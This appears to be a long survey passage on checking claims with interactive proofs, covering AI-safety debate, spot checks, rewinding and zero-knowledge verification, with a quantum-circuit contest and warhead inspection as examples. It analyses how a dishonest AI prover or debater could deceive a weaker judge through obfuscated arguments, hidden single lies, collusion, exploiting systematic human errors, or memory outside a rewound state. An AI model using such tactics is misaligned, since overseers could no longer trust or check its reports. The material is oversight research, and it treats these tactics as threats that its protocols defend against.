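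The contest also revealed a subtler weakness in this kind of checking. Its program, like Google's, generated 9,024 tests from a hash of each circuit. Participants could add operations that cancelled each other out, which changed the tests but not the circuit's function, and repeat this until the circuit passed. The best circuit in July passed all its official tests but gave wrong sums for 0.192% of 100,000 independent inputs. A circuit with that error rate passes 9,024 random tests only about once in 34 million attempts, but a computer can make that many attempts. This doesn't contradict Google's claim, which allows errors on up to 1% of inputs. But a perfect score on the 9,024 tests doesn't show that a circuit is always right, or even that its error rate is as low as the score suggests.

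### Whether the secrecy was worthwhile

Google had a serious case for hiding the circuits. Software companies usually get some time to fix a vulnerability before its discoverer publishes the details, but replacing the cryptography in a blockchain can take years. In the meantime, its users need to know how urgent the change is. An estimate without evidence could also do damage, because a cryptocurrency's value depends partly on public confidence, and anyone could spread alarm by claiming to have a better attack. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) present the proof as a way to warn people credibly without giving attackers instructions, and they urge other teams to do the same.

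The announcement largely succeeded as a warning. Its estimates turned out to be achievable, and Symbolic Software advised its clients to build all new systems with cryptography designed to resist quantum computers. The company considered the evidence strong but not conclusive, but thought preparing too early would do much less harm than preparing too late. It also called for independent teams to reproduce the result. Schrottenloher's open circuits made this possible, and anyone can now use them to confirm that circuits of this size exist without relying on Google's proof.

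The secrecy achieved much less. Gidney thinks quantum computers able to run such an attack are possible but unlikely within years, so keeping the circuits from attackers would have meant hiding them for years. The team did not expect them to stay hidden until the end of 2026. Gidney now argues that announcing a secret solution draws attention to the problem, and that knowing a solution exists can make it much easier to find. Criminals also learn from the announcement whom to threaten for the details. Gidney concludes, "We should just publish openly", and the security experts Aaronson consulted had given the same advice in the spring.

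These objections are weaker when outsiders cannot reconstruct the evidence, as with a patient's medical file. Even then, some independent experts can examine the hidden witness. OpenAI showed its Yang–Mills proof to five outside experts before publishing it, and Google could have let a similar group examine its circuits in confidence and run them on separate simulators. The public would have had to trust those experts, and any of them could have leaked the design, but an error in R alone would not have led everyone to accept a false claim.

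## Checking claims that depend on human judgment or experiment

Google's program could test a circuit by simulating it, because whether the circuit adds points correctly is a purely mathematical question. Many verification predicates require evidence from outside mathematics. Whether a contract clause is enforceable depends on a lawyer's judgment, whether a compound is toxic depends on a laboratory test (an assay), and whether a quotation is genuine may depend on what is on the web. Guan and colleagues give the example of a language model that reads hundreds of pages of a company's records and decides, for each law on a list, whether the company has broken it. An expert could check the answers by reading all the records, but this would be far too expensive to do routinely.

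### Computation with an oracle

Theorists represent the lawyer, the assay or the web as an oracle O, a function that takes a question written as a string of bits and returns yes or no. A computation can send O any question and get the answer in one step, without access to how O produced it. Chen and colleagues describe such a computation as a circuit C, made of AND, OR and NOT gates and oracle gates, each of which sends O one question that may depend on earlier answers.

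The prover's statement is that C outputs a on input x. The witness is a full record of the computation, including every answer from O. The record need not be secret, and the verifier could produce it alone by asking O every question. A protocol is useful only if it lets the verifier check the statement with far fewer questions.

A protocol relativizes if its guarantees hold for every possible oracle. Overseers want this property because nobody can write down a lawyer's judgment as an explicit function. The UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, cited by Chen and colleagues, holds that a result about interactive proofs must relativize to be relevant to AI safety. This is a rule of thumb, and a protocol that relied on some known regularity in human judgment could be an exception.

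IP = PSPACE, the theorem that interactive proofs cover every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, does not relativize. Its proof turns logic into arithmetic, replacing "p and q" with pq, and "p or q" with p + q − pq. These formulas are correct when p and q are 0 or 1. The verifier then tests the prover's claims at random values, such as p = 5 and q = 7, where "p and q" becomes 35 and "p or q" becomes −23. A false claim will almost certainly fail such a test, because two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points. But if the formula includes a lawyer's answer, the verifier would have to ask the lawyer a meaningless question whose bits are 5 and 7.

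The method still works if the oracle is a polynomial of low degree. Chen and colleagues give a protocol in which the verifier asks such an oracle only one question. They note that one can extend any database to a polynomial of this kind. However, the polynomial's value at a random point depends on every entry, so someone the verifier trusts would have to compute it from the whole database. This might be practical for a fixed archive, but it is hard to imagine for the web and impossible when the oracle is a lawyer.

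### Why a few questions are not always enough

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) proved that no protocol can efficiently check every computation that uses an oracle. Their paper, *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, appeared at a conference in December 2025. "ROM" stands for the random oracle model, in which the oracle answers each new question at random and gives the same answer whenever that question is repeated.

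A simple case illustrates their argument. Suppose a claim depends on 1,000 yes-or-no questions and is true if the number of yeses is odd. The verifier asks the oracle only 50 of them and relies on the prover for the rest. A prover can then cheat as follows:

1. The oracle would answer yes to 500 of the questions, so the claim is false. The cheating prover picks one question at random and decides to pretend that its answer is the opposite.
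2. It runs the honest prover's program, reversing the oracle's answer to that question whenever the program asks it.
3. It therefore sends exactly the messages that an honest prover would send if that answer really were reversed. In that case the claim would be true, and the verifier would normally accept.
4. The verifier can notice the difference only by asking the oracle that very question, which happens with probability at most 50/1,000, or 5%.

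The verifier accepts this false claim almost as often as it accepts true ones. Because the oracle is random, the pretended answers look as normal as the real ones. If the verifier must accept true claims at least two thirds of the time and false ones at most one third, it has to ask at least a third of the questions. Barbara and colleagues prove in general that for some computations the number of questions must grow in proportion to the length of the computation. More rounds of conversation don't help. Assuming that the prover has limited computing power doesn't help either, because the cheating prover does no more work than the honest one.

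A companion theorem covers claims that some long witness exists, for example that there is a contract in which a certain lawyer would approve every clause. For some of these claims, the prover's messages must be roughly as long as the witness, even if the verifier asks many questions.

These results are about the worst case, so they don't show that any particular legal or scientific question is this hard to check. To get round them, researchers have to assume something more, for example that a second AI system will expose the prover's lies, or that the computation doesn't depend on every answer. An oracle with extra structure, such as a polynomial or a signed oracle, can also help.

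### Debate

In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a weaker judge. Call the systems Alice and Bob, and suppose Alice claims that the number of yeses among the 1,000 questions is odd, when in fact it is even. The judge asks Alice whether the number is odd or even in each half of the list. To be consistent, she must give a false answer about at least one half. Bob, who has worked out the true answers, points to a half where she is wrong. The judge has Alice split that half in two and answer again for each part, and this repeats until one question remains, after about ten rounds. The judge puts that question to the oracle, and the answer shows that Alice was wrong. If Alice had been telling the truth, Bob could not have reached a false answer, whichever halves he chose.

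The judge thus needs only one question where a verifier with a single prover would need hundreds. According to Chen and colleagues, debate between provers of unlimited power covers all of PSPACE, and this result relativizes. In 2024, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced *doubly-efficient debate*, which requires the debaters to work in polynomial time. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, the judge in this version needs a constant number of human judgments however long the computation is, and the honest debater can keep its own work modest even if its opponent does far more.

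This depends on having an honest debater. Chen and colleagues write that debate assumes the two systems have the right incentives to argue against each other, that they are equally capable, and that one of them is truthful. If both back the same false answer, neither will point out the lie to the judge. Irving and colleagues themselves noted that debate relies on lying being harder than refuting a lie.

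An honest debater may be unable to refute a lie, even when the two debaters are equally capable. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes how this problem emerged in 2020, when people debated physics questions before human judges. The dishonest debater could often construct an argument that contained a fatal error, but neither side knew where the error was. Barnes and Christiano call such arguments obfuscated.

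Their simplest illustration concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A fast test shows that it is not prime, so it must have smaller prime factors, but Alice claims that it has none. She picks a number X and argues that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he can't say which without knowing something about where the factors are. If he could always tell, he could find a factor by having Alice try different values of X. Alice can likewise claim that Bob's proof that the test is reliable must contain an error, although she can't say where.

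Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool a judge, because one can explain that testing a number is much easier than factoring it. But they found arguments without such an obvious weakness for every physics question they studied, including ones about an iceberg and a ball on a string. In their recipe, the dishonest debater picks a sub-claim that would probably be true if the false answer were right, and that has about a 50% chance of being true anyway. It asserts the sub-claim and repeats the process. After many repetitions, it has probably introduced several false premises, from which it can easily derive the false answer.

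Suppose such an argument has 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong. If the judge examines ten steps at random, there is a 99% chance that all ten are correct. An honest argument of 1,000 steps would look much the same, because in both cases one side says that every step is right and the other says that there must be a mistake somewhere. Liars will win if the judge trusts every long argument in which nobody has found a flaw, but if the judge distrusts them all, honest debaters will lose whenever they need a long argument. They may need one often, because an expert's real reason for a belief may be an intuition built from many examples, which a layperson cannot check.

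### The reply to obfuscated arguments

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) describes a protocol in which Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice divides the claim into sub-claims, and Bob estimates the probability that each is true. The protocol works only if Alice's conclusion is stable, meaning small errors about the sub-claims would not change it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) points out two other limitations. The guarantee holds only on average over many questions, and Bob's best strategy may depend in a complicated way on how Alice lies.

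Li and colleagues propose a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. After Alice divides up the claim, Bob can object that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors, and if he is right, she loses. If he doesn't object, he picks one sub-claim at random, with probabilities he calculates from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that sub-claim. Once the debate reaches a sub-claim that is simple enough, a person judges it.

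In one example, a claim counts as true if most of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 meet both conditions. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she has lied about at least 17. Bob then has at least about a 26% chance of finding a lie if he checks one of the 66 at random. If Alice says that 50 papers meet both conditions, a single lie could change the result, and Bob would have only a 2% chance of finding it. In that case, the protocol lets him object to the argument instead of looking for the lie.

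A lie about one sub-claim may rest on further sub-claims, so the chance of catching it falls with each level. If the chance is at least 1/4 at each of three levels, Bob catches Alice in at least 1 of every 64 debates on average. Repeating the debate 200 times reduces the chance of missing the lie to about 4% or less and takes 200 human judgments. If each claim had 99 sub-claims, checking every sub-claim at the third level would take 970,299 judgments.

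Bob can follow this strategy without knowing which sub-claims are false, so it protects the judge against obfuscated arguments. But the protocol also gives up on some true claims, because an honest Alice loses if the only arguments for her claim are sensitive ones. For example, if a claim needs all of 1,000 steps to be right, every step is decisive, and the protocol doesn't let her make the argument in that form.

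Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better if it treats people as black boxes and only asks them questions. In the three-level example, if no step is less sensitive than assumed, Bob and the judge together need at least 58 human judgments to be right 95% of the time. To do much better, researchers would need to know something about how people reach their judgments.

### Robust computation and spot checks

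Chen and colleagues use a similar idea with only one prover. They call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. Their simplest protocol for robust computations has three steps:

1. The prover writes down every question in the computation with its answer, and commits to the whole list.
2. It proves that the computation gives the claimed output if one uses the answers on the list. This step involves no oracle, so an ordinary succinct argument is enough.
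3. The verifier picks entries at random, has the prover reveal them, and puts those questions to the oracle.

If the output is false, more than a fraction ε of the answers on the list must be false. If ε is 5%, each random check misses the false answers with probability at most 0.95, and 60 checks all miss them with probability at most 0.95^60, or about 0.046. This bound is the same whether the list has 1,000 entries or ten million. As with the locked boxes in the three-colouring protocol, the prover must commit to the list before it learns which entries the verifier will check.

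The commitment and the succinct argument rely on cryptography. Chen and colleagues also give protocols that are sound against provers with unlimited computing power, but these require more work from the verifier, who has to ask more questions if the computation has many levels. The questions at each level depend on the answers at earlier ones.

### When human judgment is robust

Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural assumption when the oracle is a person, because people make mistakes and a conclusion that would change if a few of their answers changed deserves little trust. They suggest making other computations robust through redundancy, for instance by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer.

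This works well for claims about averages. A company might want to know whether most of its customers find a manual clear. If 70% of 1,000 readers say yes, a prover would have to falsify at least 200 answers to reverse the result. A drug trial that compares average outcomes in two large groups can be similarly robust if the difference is large.

But many important claims depend on every answer. Suppose the company's records run to 300 pages, an expert would say for each page whether it shows bribery, and the only evidence is an email on page 212. An AI system that claims the company is innocent has to falsify only the answer for that page. Checking 60 random pages would find this lie only 20% of the time.

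Asking more experts hardly helps here. If five experts judge each page and the majority decides, there are 1,500 answers, and the prover must falsify three of them to hide the email. The verifier would have to repeat about 950 answers for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the three. Extra experts protect against random mistakes, which are unlikely to affect three experts on the same page, but they do much less against a prover that chooses which answers to falsify.

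A contract has the same structure if one bad clause can ruin the client. The order of the questions can also matter. If the first question is which country's law applies, a false answer changes all the later questions, so the prover can reach the wrong conclusion by lying once and answering the rest truthfully.

The opposite claim is often much easier to check. If the AI system says that the company did pay bribes, it can point to page 212, and the verifier needs to ask only one question. Debate can succeed where spot checks fail for the same reason. A second AI system that has read the records and noticed the email can direct the judge to the right page. Spot checks are likely to miss a single well-hidden lie, but unlike debate, they don't depend on an opponent that is truthful and knows where to look.

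### Rewinding the prover between questions

The commitment in Chen and colleagues' protocol prevents the prover from changing its list after hearing the verifier's questions. Otherwise, the prover could answer every spot check truthfully and pretend the false answers were somewhere else. In a rewindable interactive proof, the verifier prevents this by restoring the AI model to a saved state before each question.

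In the protocol of Guan and colleagues, the prover first works out the full record of the computation, including the oracle's answers. It then encodes the record with an error-correcting code, so that the encodings of any two different records differ in a large share of their positions. The prover does not send this long string to the verifier. Instead, each time the verifier needs a symbol of the string, it restores the prover to the moment just after the prover fixed the string and asks for that symbol.

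The prover can lie, but its answer about each position can depend only on that position and on what happened before the saved moment. So its answers form one string, fixed in advance. The verifier reads enough symbols to test whether the string is close to a valid record, then picks some oracle gates at random and checks their answers with O.

Police use a similar method when they question suspects in separate rooms. Guan and colleagues show that a prover that can be rewound is as useful to the verifier as several provers who cannot communicate. Barnes and Christiano had already proposed a form of this for debate. They suggested saving a copy of the debater each time it made a statement, so that the opponent could later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy would not know how the debate had continued, so it could not adapt its answer to what was said later.

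Rewinding doesn't remove the need for robustness. In the example with 1,000 questions, the cheating prover sends the same messages as an honest one after every rewind, so the verifier would still have to ask about the one reversed answer. Rewinding does reduce the work of checking robust computations, and it removes the need for cryptographic assumptions.

The main theorem of Guan and colleagues concerns an ε-robust circuit with n input bits, m output bits and S gates. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it gives the following guarantees:

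- The verifier asks the oracle a number of questions proportional to 1/ε. It works for a time proportional to n + m + 1/ε, after studying the circuit once in advance.
- The honest prover always succeeds, and its work is proportional to the size of the computation.
- A cheating prover succeeds with probability at most 1/3 in one run, even if it has unlimited computing power.

For ε = 5%, one run requires 36 questions to the oracle. Three runs require 108 questions and reduce the chance of accepting a false output to at most 1/27, or about 4%.

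#### Experiments with rewinding

Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on pictures of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection. Their oracle was a small classifier that guesses the digit from only six pixels of a picture and is right 59.4% of the time. The circuit gives the classifier many random sets of six pixels from the same picture and outputs whether a majority of its guesses agree with a given digit. The number of guesses ranged from 256 to 2^26 (about 67 million).

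The verifier queried the classifier a median of 74 to 80 times across circuit sizes, typically about 76. The number hardly changed because the circuits' robustness stayed close to 31%. At that level, the probability that 77 random checks all miss the false answers is 0.69^77, or about 4 in ten trillion. For the largest circuit, the verifier made 840,000 times fewer queries than running the circuit would take.

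The savings in time were smaller. Verifying was faster than running the circuit directly only above about seven million guesses, and for the largest circuit it took about an eighth of the time. Proving took about 60 times as long as a direct run. These comparisons are unfavourable to the protocol because the researchers had computed the classifier's guesses in advance and only had to look them up. If each answer required a person or a large model, the number of questions would matter far more than the rest of the work.

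The experiment provides limited evidence about oversight. The researchers chose 50 pictures for which the smallest circuit gave the correct digit and was at least 12.5% robust, so the results provide little evidence about how often real tasks are robust. They also point out that the verifier didn't need a prover for these circuits, because it could have estimated the majority by checking about 76 random guesses itself, as in an opinion poll. The protocol becomes necessary when a computation does something more complicated with the answers or uses them to choose later questions, and the experiment did not test such a case.

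A second experiment measured how much time rewinding saves compared with cryptographic commitments. Flock is a state-of-the-art proof system for computations without an oracle. Guan and colleagues took its core proof, which shows that someone computed a large batch of hashes correctly, and replaced the commitments with rewinding. Their prover was 1.8 to 2.1 times as fast as Flock's. On the largest batch, it took 10.6 seconds, compared with 19.8 for Flock.

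Part of the gain came from not hashing the long strings or computing them in full, and part came from a lower level of security. The error was about 2^−42, whereas Flock aims to make cheating take around 2^128 attempts. The lower level is reasonable for a live check because the verifier sees every attempt, while someone forging a Flock proof can try as often as they like in private.

#### Memory outside the saved state

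Like extraction, this guarantee fails if the prover has storage outside the saved state. An AI agent with write access to a file the verifier doesn't restore could record each question and its answer there. After the next rewind, it could read the file and choose an answer that fits the earlier ones, so its answers would no longer come from one fixed string.

The verifier would therefore have to isolate the agent from the internet, shared folders and other running programs, or restore all of them as well. The agent might even be able to use a clock to estimate roughly how many questions have come before. Isolating or restoring everything is feasible for a model that answers questions on a single machine, but much harder for an agent that sends emails and works with other agents, because nobody can restore the recipients of its emails. Restoring a large model also takes time, which the experiments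 did not count.

### Whether the oracle's answers are right

All of these protocols define the correct output as whatever the computation gives with the oracle's answers, so if the lawyer is wrong, the protocol will confirm a wrong conclusion. In the MNIST experiment, for example, the protocol checks what the majority of the classifier's guesses were. If the classifier usually mistakes a picture of a 4 for a 9, an honest prover would successfully prove that the majority of guesses were 9.

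Robustness gives some protection against occasional mistakes. If a conclusion would stay the same despite errors in 5% of the answers, and the lawyer is wrong about 2% of them, the conclusion is still the one a perfect lawyer would have reached. Systematic mistakes are more dangerous. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* reports that both the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have identified them as a weak point of debate. A debater that knows which kinds of claims people misjudge can build its argument out of them. Chen and colleagues, like Guan and colleagues, reduce this danger by fixing the computation in advance, so that the prover cannot choose the questions. But somebody then has to break the task down into questions, which may be hard if people don't understand the task well.

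The protocols also assume that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, but lawyers may change their minds, and assays vary from one run to the next. Even an honest prover could therefore have a mismatch and fail a spot check. An AI system also cannot ask a lawyer a million questions, so in practice it would have to predict most of the answers. If 99% of its predictions are right, it has only about a 55% chance of passing 60 spot checks, and if 90% are right, it almost never passes them all.

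The verifier could allow for this by accepting a few mismatches. Suppose an honest prover gets 1% of the answers wrong and a cheating prover has to falsify at least 5%. If the verifier makes 300 checks and accepts up to eight mismatches, it will reject the honest prover less than 1% of the time and accept the cheating one less than 4% of the time. This takes five times as many checks as before, and it works only if honest provers get clearly fewer answers wrong than a cheating prover has to falsify.

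Better questions can make the oracle more reliable. The post on systematic errors separates the computation that people would ideally carry out from the protocol that checks it efficiently. Designers of the ideal computation can decide, for example, whether people hear counterarguments before they answer and how to train them as judges. An assay can likewise include control samples that reveal contamination. In the vault example, however, if the oracle is a careful person watching the footage, the protocol can establish only what that person would conclude, even if the diamond is a fake.

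## Whether such checks can keep the evidence hidden

In spot checks and debate, the overseer sees the questions it asks a lawyer or a laboratory. This is harmless when the evidence is public, but sometimes the question contains the secret. In October 2026, Chiesa and colleagues asked whether an overseer can check such claims in zero knowledge. They allowed slow checks, because an employer or a business partner might accept one if it protects the data. They proved that some computations still cannot be checked in zero knowledge.

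### A medical file and a secret molecule

In the first example, an AI system reads an employee's medical file and concludes that the employee is fit to work at heights. The statement x consists of this conclusion and an identifier for the file, and the witness w is the file itself. A public computation D sends medical questions about w to a physician, who serves as the oracle, and accepts if the answers support the conclusion. The employer should become convinced that D accepts, but should not learn what is in the file.

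In the second example, an AI system has designed a drug, and a prospective partner wants evidence that the molecule has the claimed properties. Here w is the molecule's structure and the oracle is a laboratory assay. The partner would need a sample to run the assay itself, and a chemist can work out the structure from that sample.

The three-colouring protocol cannot handle these claims directly, because nobody can translate the physician's judgment into a graph. The spot checks of Chen and colleagues allow for an oracle, but the verifier has to repeat some of the prover's questions. Chiesa and colleagues point out that asking whether a molecule with a given structure binds to a target reveals the whole structure.

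### Why the verifier must learn the witness

Their proof uses a simplified version of the drug example. There are 2^m candidate molecules, each labelled with m bits, and m tests. The results form a table with one row for each molecule and one column for each test, where 0 means the molecule passed. A random oracle fills in the table, so every entry is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the others. The only way to learn an entry is to send the oracle its row label and column number. The claim is that some row contains only zeros, and the witness is the label of that row.

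For m = 3, the table has eight rows. Each is all zeros with probability 1/8, so the probability that no row is all zeros is (7/8)^8, or about 0.34. A verifier could read all 24 entries, so nothing in the table would stay secret. For m = 100, the probability that no row is all zeros is similar, about 0.37, but a verifier that asks a million questions finds an all-zero row with probability below 10^−24.

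Suppose someone has a protocol for this claim that almost always accepts true claims and rejects false ones. A cheating prover can run it while pretending that one row is all zeros:

| Row | Real table | Pretended table |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 1 0 1 | 1 0 1 |
| 001 | 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 |
| 010 | 1 1 0 | 1 1 0 |
| 011 | 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 |
| 100 | 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 |
| 101 | 0 1 1 | **0 0 0** |
| 110 | 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 |
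| 111 | 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 |

1. The real table has no all-zero row, so the claim is false. The cheating prover picks a row at random, here 101, and runs the honest prover's program with 101 as the witness.
2. Whenever the program asks the oracle about row 101, the cheating prover gives it the answer 0. It passes on the real answers about all other rows.
3. The program therefore sends the messages that an honest prover would send if the pretended table were real. In that case 101 would be a valid witness, and the verifier would almost always accept.
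4. With the real table, the verifier must almost always reject. But until it asks about row 101, it receives the same messages and the same oracle answers in both cases, so it cannot tell them apart.
5. The verifier must therefore almost always ask about row 101, including when the pretended table is real and the prover is honest. To ask, it has to send the label 101 to the oracle, so by then it knows the witness.

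When m is large, the verifier could not have found this label alone, so it must have worked it out from the prover's messages.

The pretended table isn't unusual, though it may look contrived. Overwriting a random row with zeros in a random table that has no all-zero row gives the same distribution as a random table with exactly one all-zero row. For m = 3, about 39% of random tables have exactly one such row.

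Chiesa and colleagues derive an exact bound:

completeness error + soundness error + witness-hiding error ≥ (1 − 1/2^m)^(2^m).

The witness-hiding error is the probability that someone who has seen everything the verifier saw can produce a valid witness. All three errors are averages over random tables. For large m, the right side of the inequality is about 0.37, so if the first two errors are 0.01 each, the third must be at least about 0.35. About 37% of random tables have exactly one all-zero row, so the verifier learns the witness for about 95% of those tables.

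This argument holds however long the verifier works, as long as it cannot search a noticeable share of the 2^m rows. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan had used the same table to show that fast checking is sometimes impossible. Giving the verifier more time solves that problem but doesn't help with secrecy, because the verifier still has to ask about one particular row, which reveals the secret. Limiting the prover's computing power doesn't help with either problem.

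### Witness hiding and debate

The theorem rules out even witness hiding, because the verifier obtains a complete witness. It rules out zero knowledge for the same reason. If a simulator could produce what the verifier sees, anyone could run it, see which rows the simulated verifier queries and find the witness without a prover. Searching the table for a witness is infeasible, so no such simulator can exist.

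Witness hiding would be poor protection for the employee anyway. It only prevents the employer from producing a whole file that would pass the check, so the employer could still learn that the employee has epilepsy and takes a certain drug. For some computations, no protocol can guarantee even witness hiding.

Debate does not solve the secrecy problem, although a second prover makes fast checking possible where one prover cannot manage it. If both debaters have w, the dishonest one can send it to the judge. If only the debater making the claim has w, the protocol must hide it from the opponent and the judge together, since they may cooperate. But a single program can play both roles, sending the opponent's challenges and then announcing the judge's decision. This program is a verifier in a one-prover protocol that accepts and rejects the same claims as the debate, so for the table above it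 must query the witness row. The opponent and the judge therefore learn the witness between them, even if both follow the protocol.

This proof requires the honest opponent to run in polynomial time, so it does not cover debates whose opponent has unlimited computing power. But such an opponent could read the whole table for itself, and no real AI system has that kind of power. In the debate protocol that Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras published in 2024, the prover announces the witness at the start and does not try to hide it. This makes sense when the witness is a solution that the judge wants.

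### Having the oracle sign its answers

The verifier had to ask about row 101 because it had no other way to tell a real answer from an invented one. Chiesa and colleagues solve this by having the oracle digitally sign its answers with a secret key. Anyone can check a signature with the matching public key, but nobody can feasibly sign a new message without the secret key. Given a question q, the oracle returns the answer a and a signature on the pair (q, a).

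The prover could now send the verifier a full record of the computation, with every question, answer and signature. The verifier would check the signatures and confirm that D asks these questions and accepts when given these answers. It would not have to ask the oracle anything, but the questions in the record would reveal w.

The prover therefore keeps the record secret and proves in zero knowledge that it has one. The statement consists of x and the verification key, and the witness consists of w and the signed record. The relation R runs D on w with the recorded answers and checks every signature. Because R no longer calls the oracle, it is an ordinary program, and the general theorem for NP statements applies. The cheating prover in the table example would fail because it would need signatures on the answer 0 for all three entries in row 101, and the oracle signs 0 only for the first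 entry.

The protocol has to show that the prover knows such a record, not just that one exists. For every false answer, some string would pass as its signature, even though nobody can find it, so accepting records exist for many false claims. If a prover could convince the verifier of a false claim, an extractor could recover the prover's record, which would contain a forged signature.

The construction needs hash functions for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. A cheating prover may pass a single run of the simple version with probability about 3/4, so the parties repeat it. After 128 runs, the probability is about 10^−16. The verifier does far less work than running D would take. It doesn't need an honest opponent, as debate does, or a robust computation. Chiesa and colleagues kept the construction simple to show that it is possible, and suggest using a modern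 proof system such as Flock to make it practical.

#### Who has to be trusted

The verifier now has to trust whoever signs, which in the examples is the physician or the laboratory that runs the assay. If the oracle is a database or another AI model, secure hardware can run it and sign the output. The signer must sign only genuine answers and keep the signing key secret. It also sees every question, so it must keep them confidential. The protocol hides the medical file from the employer and the molecule from the partner, but the physician still sees the file and the laboratory still sees the molecule. If the drug company bribes the laboratory to sign false results, the proof will still pass every check.

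If one physician reads the whole file, that physician could more simply sign a certificate that the employee is fit to work at heights. The construction is more useful when a conclusion combines many judgments. A heart specialist, an eye clinic and a blood laboratory could each answer a few questions and sign their answers without seeing the rest of the file. The AI system would combine the answers according to D and prove that it had done so. The employer would need a verification key for each signer, but would not have to trust the AI system.

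The statement also has to tie the evidence to the right person or object. Otherwise an AI system could prove that somebody is fit to work at heights using a healthy colleague's file. The clinic could prevent this by publishing a commitment to each employee's file. For the drug, the laboratory would have to confirm that the sample it tests is the molecule named in the signed question, because the company could otherwise submit a harmless substance.

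Repeated tests are another risk, because assays vary from one run to the next. Suppose a toxicity test wrongly passes a toxic molecule 5% of the time. If the laboratory signed a fresh result for each run, the company could order 20 tests on such a molecule and have a 64% chance of getting at least one signed pass. It could put only that result in its record, and the verifier would never find out about the others. To prevent this, the laboratory would have to sign one result for each question and return the same one whenever the company asked again.

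### Cases the theorem does not cover

The theorem shows that no method can hide the evidence for every computation that uses a random oracle, but it may still be possible to check a particular medical or chemical claim privately. In the random table, the verifier can't infer anything about row 101, even from all the other rows. Real oracles usually have more structure, which a protocol may be able to use.

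The simplest case has few possible questions. Suppose the physician's verdict depends on ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether the employee has had a seizure in the past year. There are 1,024 combinations, so the physician could judge them all in advance and publish a list of the acceptable ones. The AI system would then prove in zero knowledge that the file the clinic committed to contains one of these combinations. This relation needs no oracle. But the method fails if the verdict depends on a scan or pages of a doctor's notes, because nobody could list all the possibilities.

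The proof also breaks down if the oracle is a polynomial of low degree. The cheating prover could overwrite one row of the table and leave the rest alone, but a prover who lies about one value of such a polynomial must lie about nearly all the others. The verifier can therefore look for these lies at a random point unrelated to w, as in the protocol of Chen and colleagues. *On Succinct Non-interactive Arguments in Relativized Worlds* describes short proofs for all NP computations that use a polynomial version of a random oracle. Both results concern how much work checking takes, so secrecy would need a further argument. Similar molecules do tend to behave alike in real assays, but this structure is much looser than a polynomial's, and it is unclear whether a protocol could exploit it.

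The theorem also assumes that asking about something requires a description of it. This is true of an oracle that receives strings of bits, but people can test a sealed object without knowing what is inside.

### Inspecting a nuclear warhead

Arms control provides a well-developed example. A treaty may require a country to dismantle warheads, and foreign inspectors then need to check that the objects it presents are genuine. The host country will not reveal the warheads' design. Earlier proposals relied on a computer that would measure the object and show the inspectors only a green or red light. But neither side could be sure the computer was secure, because the host might have tampered with it and the inspectors might have found a way to read its data.

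Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a zero-knowledge protocol in 2014 in which no instrument records the warhead's design. Their 2012 paper, *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, explains the idea with marbles. Alice wants to show Bob that two bags contain the same number of marbles without revealing the number. For each of ten pairs of buckets, she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets. Bob examines nine pairs of his choice. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts both buckets.

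Suppose each bag holds 40 marbles and each of the last two buckets already holds 613. Bob finds 653 marbles in each bucket, so he knows the bags match but not how many marbles they held. If one bag had only 30, Alice could hide the difference by preparing a pair of buckets with 613 and 623, but this would work only if Bob left that pair until last, which happens one time in ten.

The warhead protocol compares each object with a reference warhead that the inspectors already trust. Neutrons pass through the object and reach detectors filled with tiny liquid droplets, some of which turn into visible bubbles when hit. The number of bubbles at each position depends on how much material the neutrons pass through, so an ordinary measurement would produce an image of the design. To prevent this, the host secretly adds bubbles to the detectors beforehand. If the two sides agree on a total of 1,200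 and the reference warhead would produce 700 bubbles at some position, the host starts that detector with 500. A genuine warhead then brings every detector to about 1,200, with random variation of about 35. The inspectors could have generated such counts themselves, so they learn nothing about the design.

A host with a fake warhead could prepare detectors that match the fake. To guard against this, the inspectors randomly choose which set of detectors to use with which object after the host has prepared them all. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) calculates the host's chance of evading detection with ten objects, one of which is the reference. If the other nine are fakes with matching detectors, the random assignment produces a mismatch unless the inspectors pair the one genuine set of detectors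 with the reference, which has a probability of 1/10. If the measurement also misses a mismatch 10% of the time, the host evades detection with a probability of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. Repeating the inspection lowers this probability.

The 2014 results came from computer simulations, as Physics World's *Nuclear-inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* reported. Philippe and colleagues then tested the method with a row of seven detectors and patterns of aluminium and steel cubes in place of warheads. The counts for a matching pattern were consistent with chance. When the researchers reversed the pattern, added a steel cube or removed one, the change was clearly detectable. Replacing one steel cube with an aluminium one was harder to detect, since a matching pattern would deviate that much about 1.3% of the time. The experiment used no nuclear material, and the researchers call for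 further tests with more bubbles and different neutron energies.

The protocol avoids the impossibility theorem because the inspectors can have an object measured without being able to describe it, and the added bubbles hide the result. No physician or laboratory has to see the secret. But the protocol establishes only that the objects match a trusted template, the reference warhead. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015) point out in *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* that if nobody has authenticated that warhead by other means, all the objects could be identical empty containers. One solution is to take the reference warhead from a deployed missile that the inspectors choose.
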